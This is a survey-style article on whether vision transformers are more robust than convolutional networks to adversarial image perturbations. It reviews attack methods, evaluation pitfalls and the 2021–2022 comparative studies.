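# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

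## Attention, convolution and how robustness is measured

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows. For most of the 2010s the best classifiers were convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over the image. In 2020 a group at Google introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through self-attention, a mechanism borrowed from language models. A change too small for a person to notice can make either kind of classifier return the wrong label. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep returning the right label despite such changes. Since 2021 researchers have disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than CNNs, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in which models they compared, how those models were trained and how strong the attacks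 were.

Studies in this field report two figures for each model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within a stated limit. Researchers usually test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. For experiments that need less computation, they use CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten classes.

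### One image through a vision transformer

A colour image of 224×224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The ViT that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) first cuts this image into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 pixels on a side and contains 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3). The same learned matrix turns each patch into a vector called a token. In ViT-Base, a common size with 86 million parameters, a token also has 768 entries. The network then puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors. Before training, these embeddings don't encode which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn the layout of an image from data.

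Twelve layers of identical shape follow. Each begins with self-attention, the step that passes information between tokens. From every token, learned matrices compute three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of Q, K and V, and let d be the length of one query. Then

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), and the output is AV.

The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Softmax turns each row of the result into positive weights that sum to one, and multiplying by V replaces each token with a weighted average of values from the whole image. Each layer of ViT-Base does this in twelve parallel "heads" with d = 64, and another learned matrix merges the results. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. It widens the token's 768 entries to 3,072, applies a smooth activation function called GELU, and narrows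 them to 768 again. The layer adds the outputs of attention and of this network to their respective inputs. After the twelfth layer, a linear classifier turns the class token into 1,000 scores, called logits, and the highest score gives the label.

### The same image through a ResNet

A ResNet processes an image at progressively lower resolution. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 50-layer version. Its first layer slides 64 filters of 7×7 pixels over the image in steps of two pixels and produces a grid of 112×112 positions. A pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, cuts this to 56×56. Sixteen blocks follow in four stages, on grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, while the number of values stored at each position grows from 256 to 2,048.

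Within a block, one layer of 3×3 filters combines information from neighbouring positions, and the 1×1 filters before and after it only recombine the values at a single position. A shortcut adds the block's input to its output, so the block computes y = F(x) + x and only has to learn the correction F. He and colleagues found that without shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one. At the end, the network averages each of its 2,048 channels over the 49 remaining positions, and a linear layer turns these averages into 1,000 scores.

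| | ViT-Base, 16×16 patches | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Disjoint 16×16 patches | Overlapping 7×7 filters |
| Grid of positions | 14×14 throughout | 112×112, shrinking to 7×7 |
| Mixing between positions | Self-attention over all tokens | 3×3 filters |
| Mixing weights | Computed afresh for each image | Fixed after training |
| Activation function | GELU (smooth) | ReLU (has a kink at zero) |
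| Normalization | Layer normalization | Batch normalization |
| Parameters | 86 million | About 25 million |

Any row of this table could be relevant to robustness. If an attacker changes one pixel, the change reaches at most 16 of the 12,544 positions after the ResNet's first layer and spreads outward from there. In the ViT it alters one token, and the first attention layer can pass the effect on to all the others. The attacker can also change the attention weights, because the network computes them from the image. However, the difference in reach is smaller in trained models than the architectures alone would suggest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information. In the lowest layers, some heads covered most of the image, while others stayed local, much as a convolution does.

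Convolution also builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn most of this. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, the ViT had clean accuracy a few percentage points below that of ResNets of comparable size. It matched or surpassed them only when trained on 14 to 300 million images. DeiT, a later ViT, needs only ImageNet, with the help of heavy augmentation (strong random changes to the training images). ConvNeXt, a convolutional network modernized with features from transformers, shows that the differences listed in the table's rows do not always occur together.

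### Adversarial examples and the ℓ∞ constraint

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network assign that label to x + r. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network, they showed a random selection of pictures that the network labelled "ostrich" after barely visible changes. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a natural-looking input x̃, with ‖x − x̃‖ very small, that causes the network to give a wrong output.

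To compare models one has to fix what "small" means. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The radius ε limits how much an attacker may change the image, and 4/255 is standard for ImageNet. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker at this radius may change all 150,528 values at once, each by up to four levels in either direction. Other norms, such as ℓ1 and ℓ2, limit the combined size of the changes instead.

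*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a change as small as four levels can fool a network. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum w·x over n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. For a 224×224 RGB image at ε = 4/255, that is about 2,361m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights all have magnitude m, randomly adding or subtracting ε at each input typically moves the sum by about 6m. The paper argues that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

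Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, confirm that adversarial changes harm accuracy more than random noise does. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The linear argument suggests a cheap attack. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

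xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and α the step size. The projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the legal range. The attack usually starts at a random point inside the permitted region.

Take ε = 4/255 and α = 2/255, and count in levels of 1/255. Three pixel values partway through an attack might change like this:

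| Original | Current | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 121 | +0.03 | 123 | 123 |
| 200 | 203 | +0.0002 | 205 | 204 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The first value moves two levels, from 0.4745 to 0.4824 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second would end up five levels from its original, so the projection reduces the difference to four. The third is still within its budget but would fall below 0, the value for black. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of 0.0002 produces the same size step as one of 0.5.

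Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and PGD was the default test of robustness for a few years.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. An attack tries only some of these perturbations and can miss adversarial examples, so accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020) that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

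The bound can be very loose. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, in which the network gave the attacker no useful gradient even though adversarial examples still existed. Some of these defenses contained steps with no derivative, some added randomness, and some were so deep in effect that the gradient vanished or exploded. With attacks adapted to each defense, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed signs of masking, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes failing.

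Masking can arise by accident, and the attack's settings can produce much the same effect. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions.

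Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure on a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to another class;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

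An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models without tuning them for any model. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13. On one CIFAR-10 defense, robust accuracy was 89.48% under the attack with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under the attack with the rescaling-invariant loss. The robust accuracy of the only ImageNet model they tested at ε = 4/255 dropped from 33.38% to 27.6%. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, so their trust in PGD was roughly justified for that model, though badly misplaced for others.

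A transformer could score as more robust than a ResNet merely because its gradients are less useful to PGD. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, applies AutoAttack under fixed rules and tests ImageNet models at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. It excludes models with zero gradients, randomness or an optimization loop at test time, and it lists a lower robust accuracy whenever another attack produces one.

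### White-box and transfer attacks

PGD needs the network's gradients, so it assumes a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights. An attacker without that access can still use a transfer attack, which crafts adversarial examples on a different network, the source, and tries them on the target. Transfer attacks work because networks share some of their errors. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits made for one small network on another with a different number of units. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them but made no errors on digits with larger random noise.

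Transfer attacks are usually much weaker than white-box attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which seven steps of white-box PGD at ε = 8/255 reduced to 50.0%. Seven-step examples crafted on a separately trained copy of the same network reduced it only to 64.2%, and examples from a normally trained copy only to 86.0%. High accuracy under transfer attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

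Transfer attacks are also useful for checking white-box attacks. If a transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack on the same model, the white-box attack is not working properly, and gradient masking is the first cause to suspect. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran transfer attacks partly for this reason in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

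The most dependable defense is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation of each training image that most increases the loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, PGD solves the inner problem approximately, using the current weights, so the perturbations are updated as the network changes.

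Adversarial training greatly improves robustness. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a normally trained network had a robust accuracy of 0.00% and an adversarially trained one had 45.84%. Comparisons of undefended models, those without adversarial training, need much smaller radii to show any difference. This is one reason why results for undefended and adversarially trained models do not carry over between the two groups.

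Each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much computation as the weight update itself, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as long as normal training. Shafahi and colleagues measured 780 minutes for normal training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD. Their faster method, which uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, took 785 minutes and gave a similar robust accuracy. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), even this method needed two days on ImageNet, while normal training took hours. Studies on ImageNet therefore often use very few steps. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) used one in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, and Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used two in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*.

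Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.01% to 87.25%. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues found that both architectures lost about 10 percentage points, with ResNet-50 falling from 76.9% to 66.77% and DeiT-S, the small DeiT, from 76.8% to 66.50%.

Researchers also disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a trade-off exists in a simple setting and argues that robust classifiers learn different features from ordinary ones. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that in linear regression the error on clean data can rise even when a predictor exists that is perfect on both clean and adversarial data. In that case, the training method is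 at fault. In the same paper, robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images, improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over adversarial training alone. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues holds in its own setting, but it does not show that the setting describes image classifiers.

### What else differs between the models

If a ViT has higher robust accuracy than a ResNet, the architecture is only one possible cause, because researchers rarely train the two in the same way.

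The most obvious difference is size. Bai and colleagues pointed out that early studies compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to a ViT-Base, with about 86 million. Pretraining data differ even more. Among the models that Shao and colleagues compared, the standard ViTs were pretrained on 14 million images before being trained on the ImageNet task, several ResNets had no pretraining, and one ResNet-50 was pretrained on 940 million images.

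The training recipes also differ. A ResNet is classically trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with tenfold cuts to the learning rate at set points and little regularization. DeiT uses AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step for each parameter, lowers the learning rate smoothly, and by default trains for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, where a ResNet often gets 100. It also relies on three forms of augmentation: RandAugment applies random distortions, MixUp blends two images together with their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Training on pasted-over images may well make a network more robust to an attacker who covers part of the picture, whatever its architecture. The activation function matters too, especially in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to create the attacks and to update the weights. Transformers usually use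 GELU, which is smooth, while ResNets usually use ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

These differences are large enough to hide an effect of architecture. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained a small ViT on ImageNet and measured a robust accuracy of 31.8% at 4/255. The same architecture reached 44.0% when they started from normally trained weights, added heavy augmentation and extended training from 50 to 300 epochs.

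Bai and colleagues tried to match everything except the architecture, comparing a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S of similar size and clean accuracy. Shao and colleagues objected that a shared training recipe can favour one side, and used public checkpoints that their designers had each tuned separately. The objection has merit, because nobody would use a ViT trained like a 2015 ResNet, and forcing one recipe on both models can handicap the transformer. But separately tuned checkpoints can show only which finished model is more robust, while the dispute is about attention and convolution. The matched comparison is better evidence on that question, provided the researchers also check how much the result changes with the recipe.

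## The first measurements, 2021: transformers appear more robust

Five studies from 2021 measured the robustness of undefended transformers and CNNs. Three concluded that transformers were more robust, while the other two found little or no difference under strong white-box attacks. Most of the models were checkpoints that other groups had trained for clean accuracy. The perturbation radii ranged from a tenth of a gray level to sixteen gray levels.

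### AutoAttack on public checkpoints

Shao and colleagues posted their study in March 2021 and later revised it to include newer networks such as ConvNeXt. They used separately tuned public checkpoints, as *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) did. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images at radii from 0.001 to 0.01 (about 0.26/255 to 2.6/255), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last two columns give robust accuracy in percent.

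| Model | Parameters | Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained with SAM | 87M | none | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | 49M | 14M | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304M | 14M | 79.2 | 46.6 | 8.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87M | 14M | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 64M | none | 82.2 | 20.8 | 0.3 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 22M | none | 80.1 | 12.9 | 0.1 |
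| Swin-S | 50M | none | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| SEResNet50 | 28M | none | 75.7 | 21.6 | 0.6 |
| VGG16 | 138M | none | 71.6 | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 25M | none | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| ResNet50-swsl | 26M | 940M | 81.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 |

The paper mainly compares the best transformer, which kept 59.8%, with the best CNN, VGG16, which kept 16.7%. The transformer benefited considerably from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Without SAM, the best ViT kept 48.1%. The CNN figure excludes SEResNet50, a ResNet that reweights its channels for each image, which the paper treats as a form of attention. Even so, the best ViT trained without SAM leads every convolutional model by more than 25 points. At a radius of 0.01, no model kept even 1%.

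Pretraining doesn't seem to explain the gap. The two CNNs pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images kept 6.5% and 8.1%, less than ResNets trained on ImageNet alone. The most robust transformer had no pretraining.

Some transformers did badly, though. Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, was less robust than most of the CNNs. T2T-ViT merges neighbouring tokens in several steps before its transformer blocks, and the 14-block version had a robust accuracy of 12.9%, below VGG16. The version with ten more blocks reached 20.8%. Shao and colleagues took this as evidence that a larger share of transformer blocks makes such a mixed network more robust. But the larger version also has wider tokens (512 entries instead of 384) and nearly three times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blocks. Among the plain ViTs, the small one was more robust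 than the base one. Shao and colleagues also report that adding convolutional layers in front of a ViT lowered its robust accuracy, and they attribute the ViTs' advantage to a lower sensitivity to high-frequency perturbations.

The ranking depended heavily on the attack. Under 40-step PGD at radius 0.001, Swin-S kept 40.0% and looked more robust than SEResNet50 (35.4%) and VGG16 (26.3%). AutoAttack reduced Swin-S to 7.9%, below both of them, while ViT-S fell only from 55.4% to 48.1%. Shao and colleagues also plotted the loss against the number of PGD steps. The loss levelled off for both ViT-S and ResNet-18, at a lower value for ViT-S, so the ViT did not look robust merely because the attack had stopped too early.

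### Certified accuracy

Attacks can only show that a model fails. To prove that a prediction cannot change, Shao and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which turns a classifier f into a new one that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[ f(D(x + δ)) = c ], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on images with such noise. At σ = 0.25, ViT-S alone classified only 5.0% of noisy images correctly. The method therefore adds a denoising network D in front of the classifier f. It keeps the weights of f fixed and trains D so that f's output for the denoised image matches its output for the clean one.

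Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the two clouds overlap so much that the vote shares can't move far. If 90% of the copies vote for one class and 10% for another, R is 0.32. With 99% and 1% it is 0.58. Because the probabilities come from a finite sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

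At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S, 26.8% for ResNet-50 and 50.4% for the ViT trained with SAM. T2T-ViT-14 again did poorly, with lower certified accuracy than ResNet-50 at small radii.

These results can be compared with the AutoAttack ones. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 0.001 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.39, so a certified radius of 0.4 covers every perturbation AutoAttack could have tried at 0.001. At that radius, certified accuracy was 44.2% for ViT-S and 31.4% for ResNet-50. The gap is 13 points, compared with 35 for the unsmoothed models under AutoAttack. ViT-S also led without an adversary, classifying 64.8% of images correctly after random noise and denoising alone, compared with 47.8% for the ResNets. The certified advantage may therefore mostly reflect how well each classifier works with its denoiser.

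### The same question at other radii

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared ViTs and ResNets that had the same pretraining data. They used a radius of one gray level (1/255) and eight PGD steps of an eighth of a level each, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Robust accuracy, in percent, depended on how much data the models had seen:

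| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 (86M) | ResNet-101x1 (45M) | ViT-L/16 (307M) | ResNet-101x3 (401M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, 1.3M images | 14.3 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, 12.8M images | 10.3 | 10.5 | 16.2 | 14.4 |
| JFT-300M, 300M images | 5.4 | 8.1 | 19.7 | 19.5 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers were clearly more robust. With more data, most of this advantage disappeared, partly because the ResNets improved and partly because ViT-B/16 got worse. This is some evidence against Shao and colleagues' view that pretraining makes little difference, although their CNNs were pretrained on different data with a different method. Under the one-step FGSM attack, the ResNet was more robust in every pair of models with extra pretraining. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the large patch layer at the start of a ViT coordinates the perturbation from a single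 gradient step over a wider area, which helps FGSM but is unnecessary for PGD's repeated steps. They concluded that the two kinds of model are "equally vulnerable" to PGD.

They also tested each image under 2,511 combinations of rotation and shift. ViTs with 16-pixel patches held up about as well as comparable ResNets, while those with 32-pixel patches did worse.

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, added MLP-Mixer to the comparison, a model that replaces attention with small fully connected layers. Their most closely matched pair was a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet alone, with clean accuracies of 76.7% and 76.1%. Twenty-step PGD at 0.3/255 succeeded on 68.3% of images for the ViT and 86.3% for the ResNet. At 1/255 the rates were 96.8% and 99.5%, and at 3/255 the attack fooled every model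 more than 99% of the time. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation needed an ℓ2 length of 0.408 for the ViT and 0.371 for the ResNet, a difference of about 10%.

At the smallest radius, 0.1/255, Benz and colleagues report a reversal, with some ViT and Mixer models easier to fool than the CNNs. This is probably an artefact of their attack success rate, which counts every wrong answer, including images the model misclassified before the attack. The rate was 44.9% for a ViT-L trained on ImageNet alone and 35.8% for ResNet-50, but the ViT had already misclassified 20.8% of the clean images and the ResNet 7.0%. Subtracting these errors leaves 24.1 points for the ViT and 28.8 for the ResNet, so the ViT no longer appears easier to fool.

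The results of Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, are less favourable to transformers than their abstract, which states that ViTs and hybrids are more robust than CNNs. They attacked ten models on 1,000 images that all ten classified correctly. Under PGD at 1/255, the small ViT was the most robust, but the two ResNets matched ViT-L and did better than ViT-B. At 4/255, every model misclassified between 98.4% and 100% of the images, and a CNN had the lowest error. An ℓ0 attack, which limits the number of pixels changed, succeeded on every image for every model. For this attack, the claim of greater robustness rests on how visible the perturbations were and how they spread over spatial frequencies, not on accuracy.

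The same study tested JPEG compression as a way to repair attacked images before classification. In this test it protected the CNN better than the transformer, cutting the error of ResNet-50 from 98.7% to 27.9% but that of ViT-B only from 99.5% to 90.2%. When the attacker took the compression into account, the errors rose to 85.4% and 94.8%, so the protection was weak even for the CNN.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, used the largest radii, 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet (about 8/255 and 16/255). They tested ViTs, ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are large ResNets pretrained on the same kind of data as ViTs. Two of the six white-box attacks, one of them the adaptive-step PGD used in AutoAttack, reduced every model's accuracy to 0.0%. The paper concludes that ViTs offer no additional security.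 That is correct for an attacker allowed such large perturbations, but these two attacks can't rank the models because all of them scored zero.

Most of the disagreement among the five studies comes from differences in the perturbation radius they used. The table lists the studies in order of radius, with the highest robust accuracy, in percent, that any transformer and any CNN reached at one radius from each study.

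| Study | Radius | Attack | Best transformer | Best CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 0.26/255 | AutoAttack | 59.8 | 21.6 |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 1/255 | PGD, 8 steps | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Benz and colleagues | 1/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mahmood and colleagues | about 16/255 | Adaptive-step PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 |

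The models and images differ from row to row, so figures can only be compared within a row. The transformers' lead is large at a perturbation radius of 0.25/255 but disappears by 4/255, the standard radius for ImageNet.

### Transfer between the two families

Several of these groups also found that adversarial examples made for one family often fail on the other. Mahmood and colleagues measured this most fully. For a source model i and a target model j, they took m = 1,000 images that both classify correctly, attacked model i, and counted how often model j was wrong:

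t(i, j) = (1/m) · (number of images k for which Cⱼ(Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ)) ≠ yₖ).

Here Aᵢ is the attack on the source and Cⱼ is the target's prediction. They ran three attacks for each pair and kept the highest rate. Some of the ImageNet results, in percent, were:

| Source | Target ViT-L/16 | Target BiT-152x4 | Target ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1 | 27.4 | 44.0 |
| BiT-50x1 | 8.4 | 24.9 | 24.7 |
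| ResNet-152 | 22.1 | 26.8 | 89.4 |

Adversarial examples transferred easily between ViTs and between ResNets, but much less often from one family to the other. The difference between attention and convolution probably does not fully explain this, because BiT models are also convolutional, yet their examples rarely fooled a ResNet or even a larger BiT. On CIFAR-10, examples from a BiT model fooled ResNet-56 only 7.0% of the time. Differences in training and pretraining can evidently block transfer as well.

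Adversarial examples also transferred better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. In Benz and colleagues' tests at 16/255, examples from ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 31.7% of images, while those from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 17.7%. Shao and colleagues found the same asymmetry using FGSM. At one gray level (1/255), Bhojanapalli and colleagues found almost no transfer either way, with PGD examples from the other family lowering accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Examples with such a small radius probably transfer poorly between any two separately trained networks.

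### An ensemble of a transformer and a CNN

If the same perturbation seldom fools both families, a defender could run one model of each kind. Mahmood and colleagues paired ViT-L/16 with a large BiT model and picked one of the two at random for every input. On ImageNet, an attack on the ViT alone always fools the ViT and fools the BiT model 26.3% of the time, so it should succeed on about 63% of images when the model is picked at random. Robust accuracy would rise from zero to about 37% without lowering clean accuracy.

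The calculation assumes that the attacker targets only one of the models. Mahmood and colleagues showed what happens otherwise by building an attack on both, the self-attention gradient attack (SAGA). Each step follows the sign of a blended gradient:

G = α₁ · ∇ₓL_CNN + α₂ · φ ⊙ ∇ₓL_ViT.

The weights α₁ and α₂ balance the two models. The map φ estimates the ViT's attention to each part of the image, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the ViT's gradient counts most where its attention is strongest. SAGA succeeded on 74.0% of images on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet. An attacker who has both models' weights can therefore defeat the defense on most images.

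The ensemble did much better against attackers without the weights. The RayS attack searches for a perturbation by querying the defended system up to 10,000 times per image. Against it, the ensemble raised robust accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 32.1 on ImageNet. In another test on CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training data and trained a substitute ViT on the ensemble's answers. Robust accuracy was 57%, which was 26.2 points higher than for a single model. Some of the gain against RayS may come from the random choice rather than from pairing attention with convolution, because an attack that learns from repeated queries is less effective when the same image can get different answers.

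### Stronger transfer attacks from transformers

A few months later, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues argued in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) that adversarial examples made on ViTs had transferred poorly because the attacks were not well suited to ViTs. A normal attack uses the loss at the end of the network, which depends on the last block's class token. But every block of a ViT produces a class token of the same length, and the final classifier can take any of them as input. Naseer and colleagues therefore treated a network with n blocks as n classifiers and attacked them all together. A perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on quirks of the last layer.

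In the DeiT models the researchers used, class tokens from the first six blocks gave almost zero accuracy when passed through the final classifier. They therefore added a small module after each block to combine the class token with a summary of the patch tokens, and trained only these modules for a single pass through ImageNet.

The tests used 5,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. For attacks generated on DeiT-B and tested on ResNet-152, the new method raised the success rate of ordinary PGD from 25.6% to 49.1%. It raised the rate from 44.7% to 70.2% for PGD with momentum, which accumulates gradients across steps, and from 59.1% to 84.9% for the attack with random image transformations at each step. Even without the new method's transformer-specific changes, the attack with random transformations succeeded more than twice as often as ordinary PGD.

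This undermines the idea that transformer examples are inherently bad at fooling CNNs, and it weakens the case for the ensemble. The strongest version of the attack, run on DeiT-B, fooled a BiT ResNet-50 on 80.1% of images and ViT-L on 78.9%, at about the radius that Mahmood and colleagues had used on ImageNet. Naseer and colleagues did not attack the ensemble itself, and its members were larger, but a random choice between two models offers little protection if the same source can fool both kinds this often. Fooling transformers with CNN examples remained hard. Even with momentum and random transformations, examples from VGG19 fooled ViT-L on only 16.9% of images, though an attacker can avoid that problem by choosing a transformer as the source.

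### One architecture under four training recipes

The white-box lead of the transformers still needs an explanation, and Shao and colleagues' own results give a reason to doubt that attention is the main one. They tested four versions of the base-size ViT, which differ almost only in training. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, robust accuracy was:

- 20.4% for DeiT-B, trained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation;
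- 39.8% for the original ViT-B/16, pretrained on 14 million images;
- 42.7% for a DeiT-B that also learned to imitate a CNN, through one additional token;
- 59.8% for the version trained with SAM.

Results for a single architecture varied by 39 points. DeiT-B was less than four points ahead of VGG16 and slightly behind SEResNet50. Training therefore made a difference here about as large as the gap between the best transformer and the best CNN. Benz and colleagues acknowledged that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

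The ViTs' lead also has little practical value. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one gray level, so saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the pixels back to their original values. The attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded values directly into the network. At 4/255, which is large enough to survive in an 8-bit file, undefended models of both kinds failed on nearly every image. The early evidence therefore supports only the claim that many of the public ViTs tolerated very small perturbations better than the public CNNs of the time. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds of model themselves to find out whether attention was responsible.

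## Comparisons with matched training, 2021 to 2022

Bai and colleagues chose two models of similar size, DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (about 25 million). They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs and reached nearly the same clean accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%. To do this, they had to shorten DeiT's usual 300-epoch recipe. They also dropped three of its regularizers: random erasing, stochastic depth (which skips layers at random) and repeated augmentation (which puts several altered copies of an image in one batch). They kept RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix because DeiT-S overfits without them. They trained ResNet-50 with its classic recipe, without heavy augmentation.

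Undefended DeiT-S and ResNet-50 models had similar robustness to AutoAttack on the ImageNet validation set. At a radius of 0.001, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At 4/255, both had 0%.

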